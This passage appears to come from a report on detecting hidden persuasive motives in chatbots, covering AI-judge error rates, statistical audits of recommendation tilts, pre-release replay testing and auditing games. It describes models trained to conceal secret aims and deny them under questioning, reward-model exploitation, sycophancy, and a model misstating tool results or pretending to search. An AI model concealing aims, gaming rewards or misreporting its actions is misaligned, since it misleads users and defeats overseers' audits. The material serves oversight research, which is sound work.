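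Computer security researchers have faced the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every attack could wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 100,000. Axelsson also expected that people who see mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

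Nobody knows how often chatbots push users for hidden reasons, but companies do search conversations for very rare signs of user distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI accepts some false positives in this search because a stricter system would miss too many people in danger.

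Prevalence also depends on where one looks. A hidden push might appear in one reply in 1,000 across a whole platform, but in half the replies of a single shop's assistant. With the same error rates, 88% of the replies the judge flagged from that assistant would contain a hidden push. Specific complaints can therefore help by directing the search to where hidden pushes are more common.

Trained detectors have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs on all the replies that open models gave when they had no goal or an overt one, and 9.1% of those replies were exploitative pushes. The best version had an AUROC of 94%. It caught 67% of the pushes, but only 65% of the replies it flagged were pushes. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same, only about 16% of its flags would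 be right. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the pushes are, so a high score doesn't guarantee that most flags are right.

### How low can the false positive rate go?

A false-positive rate below 0.7% is possible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. One category was severe "reality distortion potential", which includes conversations where the chatbot confirms a user's delusion of persecution. The models put 0.076% of the conversations in this category. Even if all of these ratings were wrong, the models would have wrongly flagged only about 0.076% of the conversations that didn't belong there, about a tenth of the 0.7% limit.

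This shows that an AI judge can flag very few conversations when it has a narrow definition and looks for blatant cases, but not that its flags are correct. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings and found that over 95% of its answers were within one step of the human answer on a four-step scale. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the classifier rated severe would therefore count as agreement. A slight preference for one brand is also much harder to see than a delusion that the chatbot confirms in capital letters.

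It is also hard to prove that a judge's false positive rate is low enough. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to look for invented consensus, it made no mistakes. But that category had only about 200 innocent replies, and a judge with a false positive rate of 1.5% would have roughly a 5% chance of flagging none of them. To rule out a rate above 0.7% with 95% confidence, a judge would have to assess more than 400 innocent replies without flagging any.

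A larger test would also need more accurate labels. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), people chatted with a model that followed a script that set when to use a manipulative tactic, while a classifier monitored the conversation. Human coders confirmed the intended tactic in 88% of the turns meant to contain one, but they also found a manipulative tactic in 2% of the turns meant to be neutral. If scored against this script, even a perfect classifier would appear to have a false positive rate of 2%, nearly three times the limit. The researchers therefore treat a mismatch between the classifier and the script as a disagreement, not necessarily an error.

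Srivastav and colleagues' labels also came from their experimental set-up. Three annotators checked a tenth of them, and their majority verdict matched at least 95% of the labels in seven of the ten categories, but only 87.5% for needless refusals and unsafe code. Some replies also showed a hidden intention other than the one they were meant to show, so a judge that correctly detected it could have been marked as giving a false positive. The scores may therefore somewhat understate the judges' accuracy, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain why o3 missed half of the replies that had a hidden intention.

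### Would real conversations be harder?

Srivastav and colleagues argue that their test is a best case for judges, because the manipulation is overt, each reply stands alone and the categories are clear. If judges fail here, they should do worse on subtle influence in real use. This seems right for the washing-machine reply, whose only fault is giving the repair just half a sentence.

Jiang and colleagues also made their test easier by evaluating detectors only on replies that two AI models had labelled the same way. The models agreed well on whether a reply pushed the goal (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on whether it exploited the customer (0.60). The tests therefore left out many borderline replies, which a detector in a real shop would also have to classify. The decisions were also invented, always had two options and came in a single message, while real customers ask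 follow-up questions and change their minds.

Longer conversations could make a hidden motive easier to detect because they give a judge more text. A chatbot that returns to the same product four times is more conspicuous than one that mentions it once. But longer conversations could also make detection harder, because the influence may build up slowly. Sharma and colleagues found a risk of distorted beliefs in several groups of conversations, and in most of these groups the problem grew as the conversation went on. Users would make a claim, the chatbot would confirm it, and they would then use the confirmation to support a bigger claim. A judge that reads one reply at a time might flag none of the replies, because each could look like a small concession.

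The labelling in Jiang and colleagues' study also gives some reason for optimism. The two models that labelled the replies were fairly old open models, but they had been told which option the operator wanted and examined each sentence in turn. Where the two human annotators agreed, the models' shared labels matched theirs 96% of the time. Newer AI judges, which weren't told the goal and answered one general question, reached at most 62%. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but readers seem to be much more reliable at checking for a particular aim they already suspect than at discovering one they don't.

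### Using flags to choose what to read

A precision of 7% is too low for blocking replies automatically, because the system would block about 14 replies without a hidden motive for each reply with one. Flagging is more useful for choosing which replies people should read. If 1% of replies have a hidden motive, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random replies will find about ten of them, while a reviewer who reads 1,000 flagged replies will find about 69. At a minute each, reading all 106,300 flagged replies would take about 1,770 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and would still miss the 2,700 replies with hidden motives that the system did not flag.

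Detectors that give scores can be more useful than those that give only a yes or no, because reviewers can start with the highest scores. Jiang and colleagues also suggest flagging replies more readily when the customer mentions distress or money worries, since detectors miss the most exploitation in those conversations. Reviewers would see more innocent replies, but their time would go to the people most at risk.

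Another way to reduce the reading is to screen conversations with a cheaper model before using a better one. Sharma and colleagues had a small model discard clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model classify the rest. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so the larger model never received the others.

If two judges had GPT-5.4's error rates and made mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a reply would raise precision from 7% to 35% but lower the share of guilty replies caught from 73% to 53%. Real judges would probably share some mistakes. Without a description of the category, GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the deliberately vague replies, GPT-5.4 missed 99.5% and o3 missed all of them, so using any of these models as a second judge would have added almost nothing.

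A human reviewer can correct many of the false flags for exploitation by checking whether the customer mentions a worry and the chatbot uses it as a reason to buy. But the reviewer can't reliably tell whether an operator told the chatbot to do this. In the washing-machine reply, even spotting a problem in the text would be difficult, because the customer disclosed no weakness and every statement is true. The reviewer might notice that the reply says little about the repair, but would have to see what the chatbot tells other customers to know whether it always does this.

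## What can many conversations reveal that one cannot?

Suppose an unbiased adviser would tell half of the people who ask about an old washing machine to buy a new one, and the household-advice chatbot tells 53% of them to. No reader could pick out the extra recommendations, because an unbiased chatbot might have given any one of them. But in a million such conversations, the chatbot would tell 30,000 more people to buy. Counting the recommendations can expose the bias if there are enough conversations and someone knows that the figure should have been 50%.

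### How many conversations does it take?

In 100 conversations, an even-handed chatbot recommends a new machine about 50 times, but luck easily moves that count by five in either direction, so 53 recommendations would prove nothing. In larger samples the effect of luck on the percentage shrinks, while a steady tilt stays the same size. A standard formula gives the number of conversations that an investigator needs in each of two groups, one from the suspected chatbot and one from a reference chatbot:

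n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates, 0.53 and 0.50. With a = 1.96, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the chatbots don't differ (the "5% level"). With b = 0.84, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size ("80% power"). The result is 7.85 × 0.4991 / 0.0009, or about 4,350 conversations per group. At that size, the tilted chatbot would recommend about 130 more new machines than the reference, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about 47.

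Smaller tilts quickly become expensive to find, because the formula squares the difference:

| Tilted rate, compared with 50% | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 53% | 4,350 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

The developer of a popular chatbot has enough conversations for any row of this table. But the formula assumes that the conversations are independent, so 4,350 answers to one question about one washing machine would establish a tilt on that question but give little evidence about other purchases.

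### What would an untilted chatbot say?

The 50% in this example is an assumption, and a developer can't look up the real figure. The developer could compare the model with the previous one instead, but if both learned about appliances from the same sales-heavy web pages, they will share the tilt and the comparison will show no difference.

Another company's model is a more independent reference. Anthropic researchers gave models from four companies more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between values, and each model had its own pattern of priorities. Such a comparison shows that models differ, but not which of them is biased, and it misses any bias they share. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) suggests that shared biases exist. It reports that commercial AI search engines significantly favour well-known brands, both in what the models recommend from memory and in the web pages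 they cite, so comparing two such engines could easily miss this preference. Even when the preference is measured, it is hard to judge, since some brands are popular because they are good.

The reference material can itself be lopsided. For *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a researcher wanted to test AI agents on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using equal numbers of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. But the articles were drawn from those that chatbots had cited in September, which included too few right-leaning ones for three of the questions. The count alone doesn't show whether chatbots avoid right-leaning publishers or those publishers wrote less about those questions.

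A developer must also think to measure the relevant choice. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had a user trial and plenty of traffic, but no release test for sycophancy. Developers can partly address this by counting many choices at once, such as recommendations of each of 1,000 brands. At the 5% level, about 50 brands would then appear to be favored by chance, even if the chatbot favored none. A stricter threshold can keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it raises the sample needed to detect a 3-point tilt from 4,350 conversations to about 13,300. That is only about three times as many for a search 1,000 times as wide, though each brand needs its own 13,300 conversations in which recommending it would make sense.

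### Changing one thing about the user

An investigator who suspects that a chatbot treats some users differently can send it the same question twice, changing only one attribute of the user, such as age, and compare the answers. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) uses a typical template for such questions. It has a slot for a description of the customer, then asks the model to choose between two products based on their description, price, rating and number of reviews. The model must end with a line naming A or B, so that a program can count the choices. Other slots hold product claims of different strength, from "formulated with dermatologist input" to a Stanford partnership and an award.

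Pairing also reduces the number of conversations needed. If the chatbot gives both versions of the customer the same advice in 90% of pairs, only the other 10% carry information about the difference. About 870 pairs are then enough to detect a 3-point tilt, whereas separate groups would need 4,350 conversations each. This advantage disappears if the chatbot's advice often varies at random.

Changing only one thing between conversations can be difficult. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) tested whether answers before the 2024 European elections depended on where the user lived. It placed search-engine bots in five countries, but simulated location for language models by asking in each country's main language. A model that answers differently in Polish and Portuguese may be reacting to the user's country, or it may have learned from different texts in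 the two languages.

### Counting recommendations from outside

Written templates also differ from the questions people ask. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions, with a median length of eight words, from public collections of real chatbot conversations. They put each question three times to ChatGPT and Gemini through the public websites and again through the APIs, the interfaces software developers use. They also entered the questions into Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview. This produced 1,536 answers.

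When ChatGPT's website recommended a product, it stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", 79% of the time. Gemini did so 7% of the time and AI Overviews 2%. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of its recommendations, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. But for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, some of the service's three answers named a best product and others didn't. Someone who asked only once could therefore have mistaken a chance result for the service's consistent behavior.

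Collecting thousands of answers through an API is convenient, but those answers may differ from what consumers see on a chatbot's website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to both, typically a fifth of a second apart. On average, ChatGPT's website and API had only 12.0% of their displayed web domains in common, and Gemini's had 14.8%. Part of the gap may be ordinary variation between repeated requests, and the researchers could not confirm which model the ChatGPT website was running. Still, a researcher could make 4,350 API calls and get a precise measurement of a chatbot that consumers never see. The study measured how the services present products, but it had no standard for which products an impartial adviser would have picked.

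The results of political audits depend even more on the chosen standard. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots before the Swedish election of 2026 and found that their output tended toward the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. The paper cites a similar American test in which every model leaned toward the Democrats. The chatbots in the Swedish test lean left if the standard is the midpoint between the parties, but hardly lean at all if it is the party with the most voters.

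The same issue explains two results that seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates from real traffic that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any signs of political bias. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. OpenAI's figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also looked for signs of bias within each response, such as personal opinions, one-sided coverage or inflammatory language. A chatbot that gave a fair-minded answer every time but favored the same side in 53% of close questions would score almost perfectly on that test.

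### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers have the real conversations that outsiders lack, and they can use them to test a model that nobody has talked to yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to that message.
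2. Remove the old model's reply and let the candidate model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and check the forecast.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the real rates. For the earlier versions, they forecast retrospectively.

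The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among behaviours that became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, it got the direction right in 92% of the cases that could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which got 54% right. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors as about a factor of ten. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall, and the replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours.

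| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

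The third row matters most here, because OpenAI's definition of that category includes manipulation in the relationship between user and chatbot. The forecast suggested a slight improvement, but the real rate was two and a half times the previous model's. For forecast errors in general, the team found that most of the largest came from technical differences between the replay and the live product. The replay also generates only one reply, while reliance develops over a conversation, but simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in early experiments.

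Running the old and new models over the same conversations cancels some of these errors. The replay estimated 14.3 cases of hateful content per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both estimates were too low, but the comparison correctly showed an increase. A developer could test for the washing-machine tilt by replaying several thousand purchase questions through both models and counting the recommendations. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a deployed model, but the 20 tracked behaviours don't include favouring a brand, and each grader judges one reply at a time.

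Real conversations also make it harder for the model to recognise a test. When asked to sort conversations, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the conversations from conventional test suites.

The team calculated how rare a new misbehaviour could be before the search was likely to miss it. Suppose that the search reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the risk of missing any of them is at most 5%. The assumption about detection is generous, given how often AI judges miss a hidden push when they don't know what to look for. The best evidence for it is a single retrospective test, which showed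 that the search would have found GPT-5.1's use of the browser as a calculator, a fairly common behaviour.

Developers can look for rarer behaviour by choosing conversations where it is more likely, then correcting their estimate of how common it is to account for that selection. OpenAI's LASER sampling method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. This approach requires some idea of which conversations are likely to contain the behaviour.

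Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 64% of comparisons the replay correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. The signal is weak, but outsiders can get it for any company's chatbot.

### Simulating the rest of the product

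Conversations are harder to replay when the chatbot also takes actions. Replaying a shopping assistant's conversation, for example, could place real orders. OpenAI avoids this by having another model simulate the tools' responses. Using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with a coding agent, OpenAI gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to networks. A judge model then compared real and simulated continuations. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of this help.

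Operators can simulate their own deployments too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. This kind of test finds malfunctions, but 100 conversations are far too few to reveal a 3-point tilt, and an operator that wanted its chatbot to favour one brand would count that tilt as correct behaviour.

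### Sorting live traffic without reading it

After releasing a chatbot, a developer can group its conversations by what happens in them and look for patterns nobody predicted. Sharma and colleagues did this with the 1.5 million Claude conversations they had screened and rated for signs that users were losing their grip on facts, values or decisions. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that keeps researchers from reading individual chats. For each conversation in a category, a model wrote a short description of what the chatbot and the user did. Software grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length. The 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs yielded 132 summaries.

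The groups show that the same exchange keeps happening to different people, which a single transcript can't show. In one group, Claude told people that their partners were toxic or manipulative and that they should leave. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, but fewer than 1% of those about software did. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing something outright.

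Anthropic concludes that Claude was not pushing people in a direction. Users asked what to do or whether they were right, and Claude told them. The summaries fit this conclusion, but the method was not designed to detect pushing. The ratings measure how far users hand over their judgement, not which way Claude leans. If Claude told 53% of unhappy couples to separate when a balanced adviser would tell 50%, the ratings would be the same. To find that bias, someone would have to count Claude's verdicts and compare them with another model's on the same conversations.

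The study examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk increased over that period, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different set of people may have been rating conversations, and the researchers could not separate these explanations. Replaying the same conversations through the models from before and after June would show how much the models contributed.

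### What the totals leave out

A motive that affects only a few people may barely change the average. Suppose the chatbot recommends the new washing machine to 80% of susceptible users and 50% of everyone else, and that 2% of users are susceptible, as in the experiment with the therapy chatbot. The overall rate is then 50.6%, and detecting the difference from 50% would take about 109,000 conversations per group. If the developer looked only at susceptible users, about 36 conversations per group would be enough. But the developer would have to know which users are susceptible, and the cue can be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. If only a particular name or phrase triggers the motive, it may not appear in the sample.

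Examining conversations separately can miss influence that builds up over weeks. Sharma and colleagues had to do this because of privacy restrictions, so they couldn't tell whether someone who first asked for advice later began asking for permission. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on single exchanges and may miss such patterns. Repeated surveys don't easily solve this problem. When Velez and colleagues had an assistant argue covertly about basic income, they surveyed participants' opinions seven times over eight weeks. None of the surveys showed a detectable effect, though each had more than 2,300 answers. The assistant's replies would have been easier to test than users' opinions, since users whose assistant was told to argue for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose assistant was told to argue against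 it.

The data that developers analyze leaves out much of the traffic. OpenAI's replay used only conversations from users who allow the company to improve its models with their data. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The household-advice chatbot would normally run on the API, so the replay could not have detected a sales instruction from its operator. The operator has those conversations, but it may be the party with the motive, and an honest operator may have too few conversations to notice anything. A site that gets 300 questions about washing machines a month would need more than 14 months to collect 4,350.

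Even complete data can mislead a developer that measures the wrong outcome. Among conversations that Claude's users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when people had apparently acted on Claude's advice or moral verdicts, often with regret, but it remained above average when they had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it. Similarly, a shop that compares two versions of its chatbot by revenue will count a tilt toward the €600 machine as an improvement.

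## Can an audit find a motive that the model conceals?

Counting a chatbot's recommendations can confirm a suspected motive, but auditors often start without a suspicion. They look for hidden aims by questioning the model, putting it in unusual situations and, if the developer allows it, searching its training data and activations. The model may deny having any such aim. To measure how well audits work, researchers train a model to have a secret aim and ask people who don't know the aim to find it.

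### The auditing game of 2025

For their game, Marks and colleagues used their version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that does whatever reward models supposedly rate highly. They had trained it on invented documents describing the 52 supposed errors of reward models, and it exploited even the five that they had not trained it to exploit. At first it sometimes revealed this aim when asked to explain its behaviour, so the researchers also trained it to keep the aim secret, even under hostile questioning.

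Four teams that knew none of this then audited the model. They had about a day to look for anything worrying. After that, the organisers planned to point out one odd behaviour, a tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, and give the teams up to two more days to explain it. To succeed, a team had to work out that the behaviour came from exploiting reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

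Three teams had the model itself and a large sample of its training data, including 4.5 million pretraining texts, of which about 450 were the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only converse with the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the aim | Hours the team worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, data and a tool for reading activations | Looked at what became active inside the model when it read a sentence about worrying AI behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
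| 2 | The same | Catalogued odd behaviours and traced them to patterns inside the model | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and data, without the tool | Got the model to let slip some keywords, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 started as one team. A member in New York found the hidden motive in 90 minutes, before most of the others, in California, were awake, so the organisers split the team to let the rest attempt the audit themselves. The New York researcher had given the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which internal patterns responded. One of them also responded to the invented documents, which revealed the motive.

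Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The team began replies with what looked like a private note about things the model should remember not to mention, and generated hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study of those models' errors. The study exists only in the invented documents, so searching the training data for it would have revealed them immediately. The team found the documents slightly sooner by luck, because the AI that wrote them kept reusing the same made-up names and a search for one "Carlos Mendoza" turned up another.

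Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 errors if asked about the study by name, but the team had no reason to ask. The team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 on average on a scale of 1 to 10, but could not rule out that somebody had trained each odd behaviour separately. Looking at the training data would have refuted that explanation. The teams also spent time on false leads. Two investigated why the model gave the year as 2025, and some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers it tended to add to its answers.

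A follow-up weakened the case that Team 1's speed seemed to make for reading a model's internals. Marks and colleagues used the same sentence to search the training data by meaning, with a small open model unrelated to the one under audit, and an invented document came up as the 20th closest match. The successful teams differed from the fourth in being able to search the data.

That advantage may be much smaller in a real audit. The invented documents stated the model's secret in plain English, but an accident of training leaves no such description. For example, the thumbs-up ratings that helped to make GPT-4o flattering were just ratings, so a search of them would probably not have found an account of the problem. Marks and colleagues accept that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with data. The game is also weak evidence about which technique is fastest, because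 it had only four teams and they differed in size and background. Nor does one outside team's failure prove that outsiders always fail.

### A replication that kept its secret better

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, so that anyone could practise auditing it. Before its training in concealment, when a user asked about its habit of giving odds as well as percentages, it attributed the habit to errors in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After the training, it described the same habit as a flexible way of expressing probabilities.

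An automated interrogator then held 100 conversations with each version. The concealing version confessed in almost none of them, even when the interrogator was given the secret or could write the beginning of the model's replies.

Two other techniques worked on the original model but failed almost completely in the replication. Training a model to keep a secret when it writes as the assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret when it writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues had the original model write the user's side of the conversation as well, and the simulated user revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of conversations, compared with 0.2% for the assistant. When they gave the model a text to complete about an unnamed assistant that behaved strangely, it revealed the information 11.4% of the time.

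The only lead was an internal pattern that was active both when the model exploited an error and when it read the invented documents. But the pattern also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects in the ordinary Llama model, and the researchers did not run a new game, so it is unclear whether an auditor who didn't know the answer would have noticed it.

A chatbot's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no hidden motive if training has rewarded such denials. The researchers rewarded them on purpose, but ordinary training could have a similar effect if raters prefer a chatbot that presents itself as neutral.

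### An automated investigator with thirteen sets of tools

A game with human teams takes days and yields four results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent as the investigator, which let the researchers repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used two methods to train all of them not to confess.

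The investigator can send messages, write system prompts and hold long conversations with the model. It logs its observations, keeps a list of suspected behaviours, and then submits up to ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess matches the real behaviour. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits for each combination of tools and model, more than 11,000 in all.

The investigator succeeded in about 37% of audits with conversation alone and in slightly more than half with the best tools. These tools use the model's answers rather than its internals. A second AI model writes a large, varied batch of prompts, the tool runs the audited model on all of them, and the investigator receives all the answers.

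Flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because they appeared in nearly every reply. Behaviours that depend on the situation were much harder to find. One model gave gushing feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator who never mentioned Anthropic would not see the behaviour. The tool that solved this case had the model write messages as various users. Because the model's training conversations had involved Anthropic staff, it produced messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". When the tool sent these messages back to the model as real questions, it responded with gushing feedback. The same method might expose a shop's chatbot that targets one kind of customer, provided that its training data described those customers.

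The 37% success rate is an average over behaviours that differ widely in difficulty, so repeating audits helps less than that figure suggests. If every audit had the same independent 37% chance of success, five audits would find the behaviour 90% of the time. If the investigator instead always found five of the 14 behaviours and never found the other nine, its average would be 36%, but repeating the audits would add nothing. The real results lie between these extremes. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator never found the behaviour through conversation, but it succeeded 88% of the time with help from a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

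All 56 models concealed something, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model that conceals nothing. The investigator can make up to ten guesses per audit, and at least nine are normally wrong or redundant even when the audit succeeds. A developer would have to check every guess, and counting is useful for this. To check ten suspected tilts of three percentage points each while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, the developer would need about 7,400 conversations per group for each tilt. A large company could afford that, and it takes far fewer conversations than searching for a tilt in every possible direction.

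### Why good tools often did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Several tools that passed this test barely improved the audits.

The investigator never saw some of the evidence because it typically used a tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. That is too few attempts to find a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The best tools partly solved this by running a large batch of prompts each time the investigator called them.

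Other tools produced too much irrelevant or false information. Lists of active internal patterns contained many irrelevant entries, and some attempts to make models more honest led them to make sinister-sounding statements that had no basis. Investigators who believed these statements wasted the rest of the audit pursuing them. Sometimes investigators saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as an unimportant quirk.

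People have also overlooked or discounted evidence they already had. One of Marks and colleagues' teams had the model write text from an empty prompt. This produced a few long passages that briefly mentioned the reward-model errors, but nobody noticed. OpenAI also released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. A better detection tool does not necessarily lead to a better audit, because someone still has to recognise that what it finds is important.

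### Can a model learn to confess?

An auditor could also train the model to answer honestly before questioning it. In *Spilling the Beans*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, then replied honestly when the user asked whether the answer was true. None of the exchanges concerned secret aims.

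The researchers then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt and orders to keep that objective confidential. In one task, the model tutored a student while trying to get the student to visit a suspicious website. In another, it booked flights for a group and had to use American Airlines even though other airlines were much cheaper. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had goals beyond helping the user.

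The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned version nearly always admitted to one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases when it had none. This gives an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that the interrogation detects every hidden objective and makes no false accusations. When asked to complete a sentence about its secret objective, the tutor said it was trying to increase traffic to an external website. Across the four tasks, the interrogation recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective. It worked best when the interrogator began with a multiple-choice question and then asked open ones. Asking about harm worked less well, partly because an overpriced flight isn't obviously harmful.

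These results are promising for detecting operators' sales goals. Suppose that ten of 1,000 shop assistants have a secret sales goal. An interrogation that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 20 assistants, half of them correctly. That is far better than the 7% precision of an AI judge that reads replies without being told what to look for. But the innocent versions in the experiment had no confidential instructions, whereas an honest shop may well tell its assistant not to reveal supplier prices. Li and colleagues have not shown that the fine-tuned model would distinguish this kind of secret from a hidden sales goal. A developer that can read its operators' system prompts would also not need a confession.

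A motive that the model acquired in training is harder to find, because the model has no instruction to repeat. In AuditBench, before models were trained to conceal a behaviour, those that had learned it from documents describing it confessed in reply to about 51% of questions. Models that had only seen examples of the behaviour confessed in reply to about 9%. The researchers found even the 9% surprising, since nobody had told these models what they were doing. A chatbot that picked up a preference for new washing machines from sales-heavy web pages would be more like the second group. It may be willing to answer honestly but unable to describe its own preference.

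### What screening the training data can catch

Some hidden motives are easier to find in the training data than in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who could only converse with a model missed its narrow loyalty unless they knew whom it served, while an AI model that screened the training data flagged the loyalty. A developer controls its own training data, and screening it doesn't depend on what the finished model reveals.

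Screening is therefore a good defence against planted text that looks wrong to a reader, but it is much weaker against motives that nobody planted. The therapy chatbot learned harmful behaviour even from the mild conversations that a filter had let through. In subliminal learning, the training data consisted of numbers. An appliance seller's article about washing machines is ordinary, and only the proportion of such articles in the whole collection would explain a tilt. To find that proportion, developers would have to count the articles in the training data, and they would again face the problem of deciding what a balanced collection would look like.

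Searching the training data also requires a starting point. When Marks and colleagues searched for descriptions of the odd behaviours, they often found the invented documents. Searching with examples of the behaviours usually failed unless the examples mentioned AI. A developer that already knows its chatbot pushes a brand can search the data for the reason, but it is unlikely to discover the push from the data alone.

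### Are planted motives a fair test?

Every success rate above comes from tests on motives that researchers planted in a model, usually through brief extra training. If planted motives are easier to find than motives that arise on their own, these rates overstate how well audits detect the latter.

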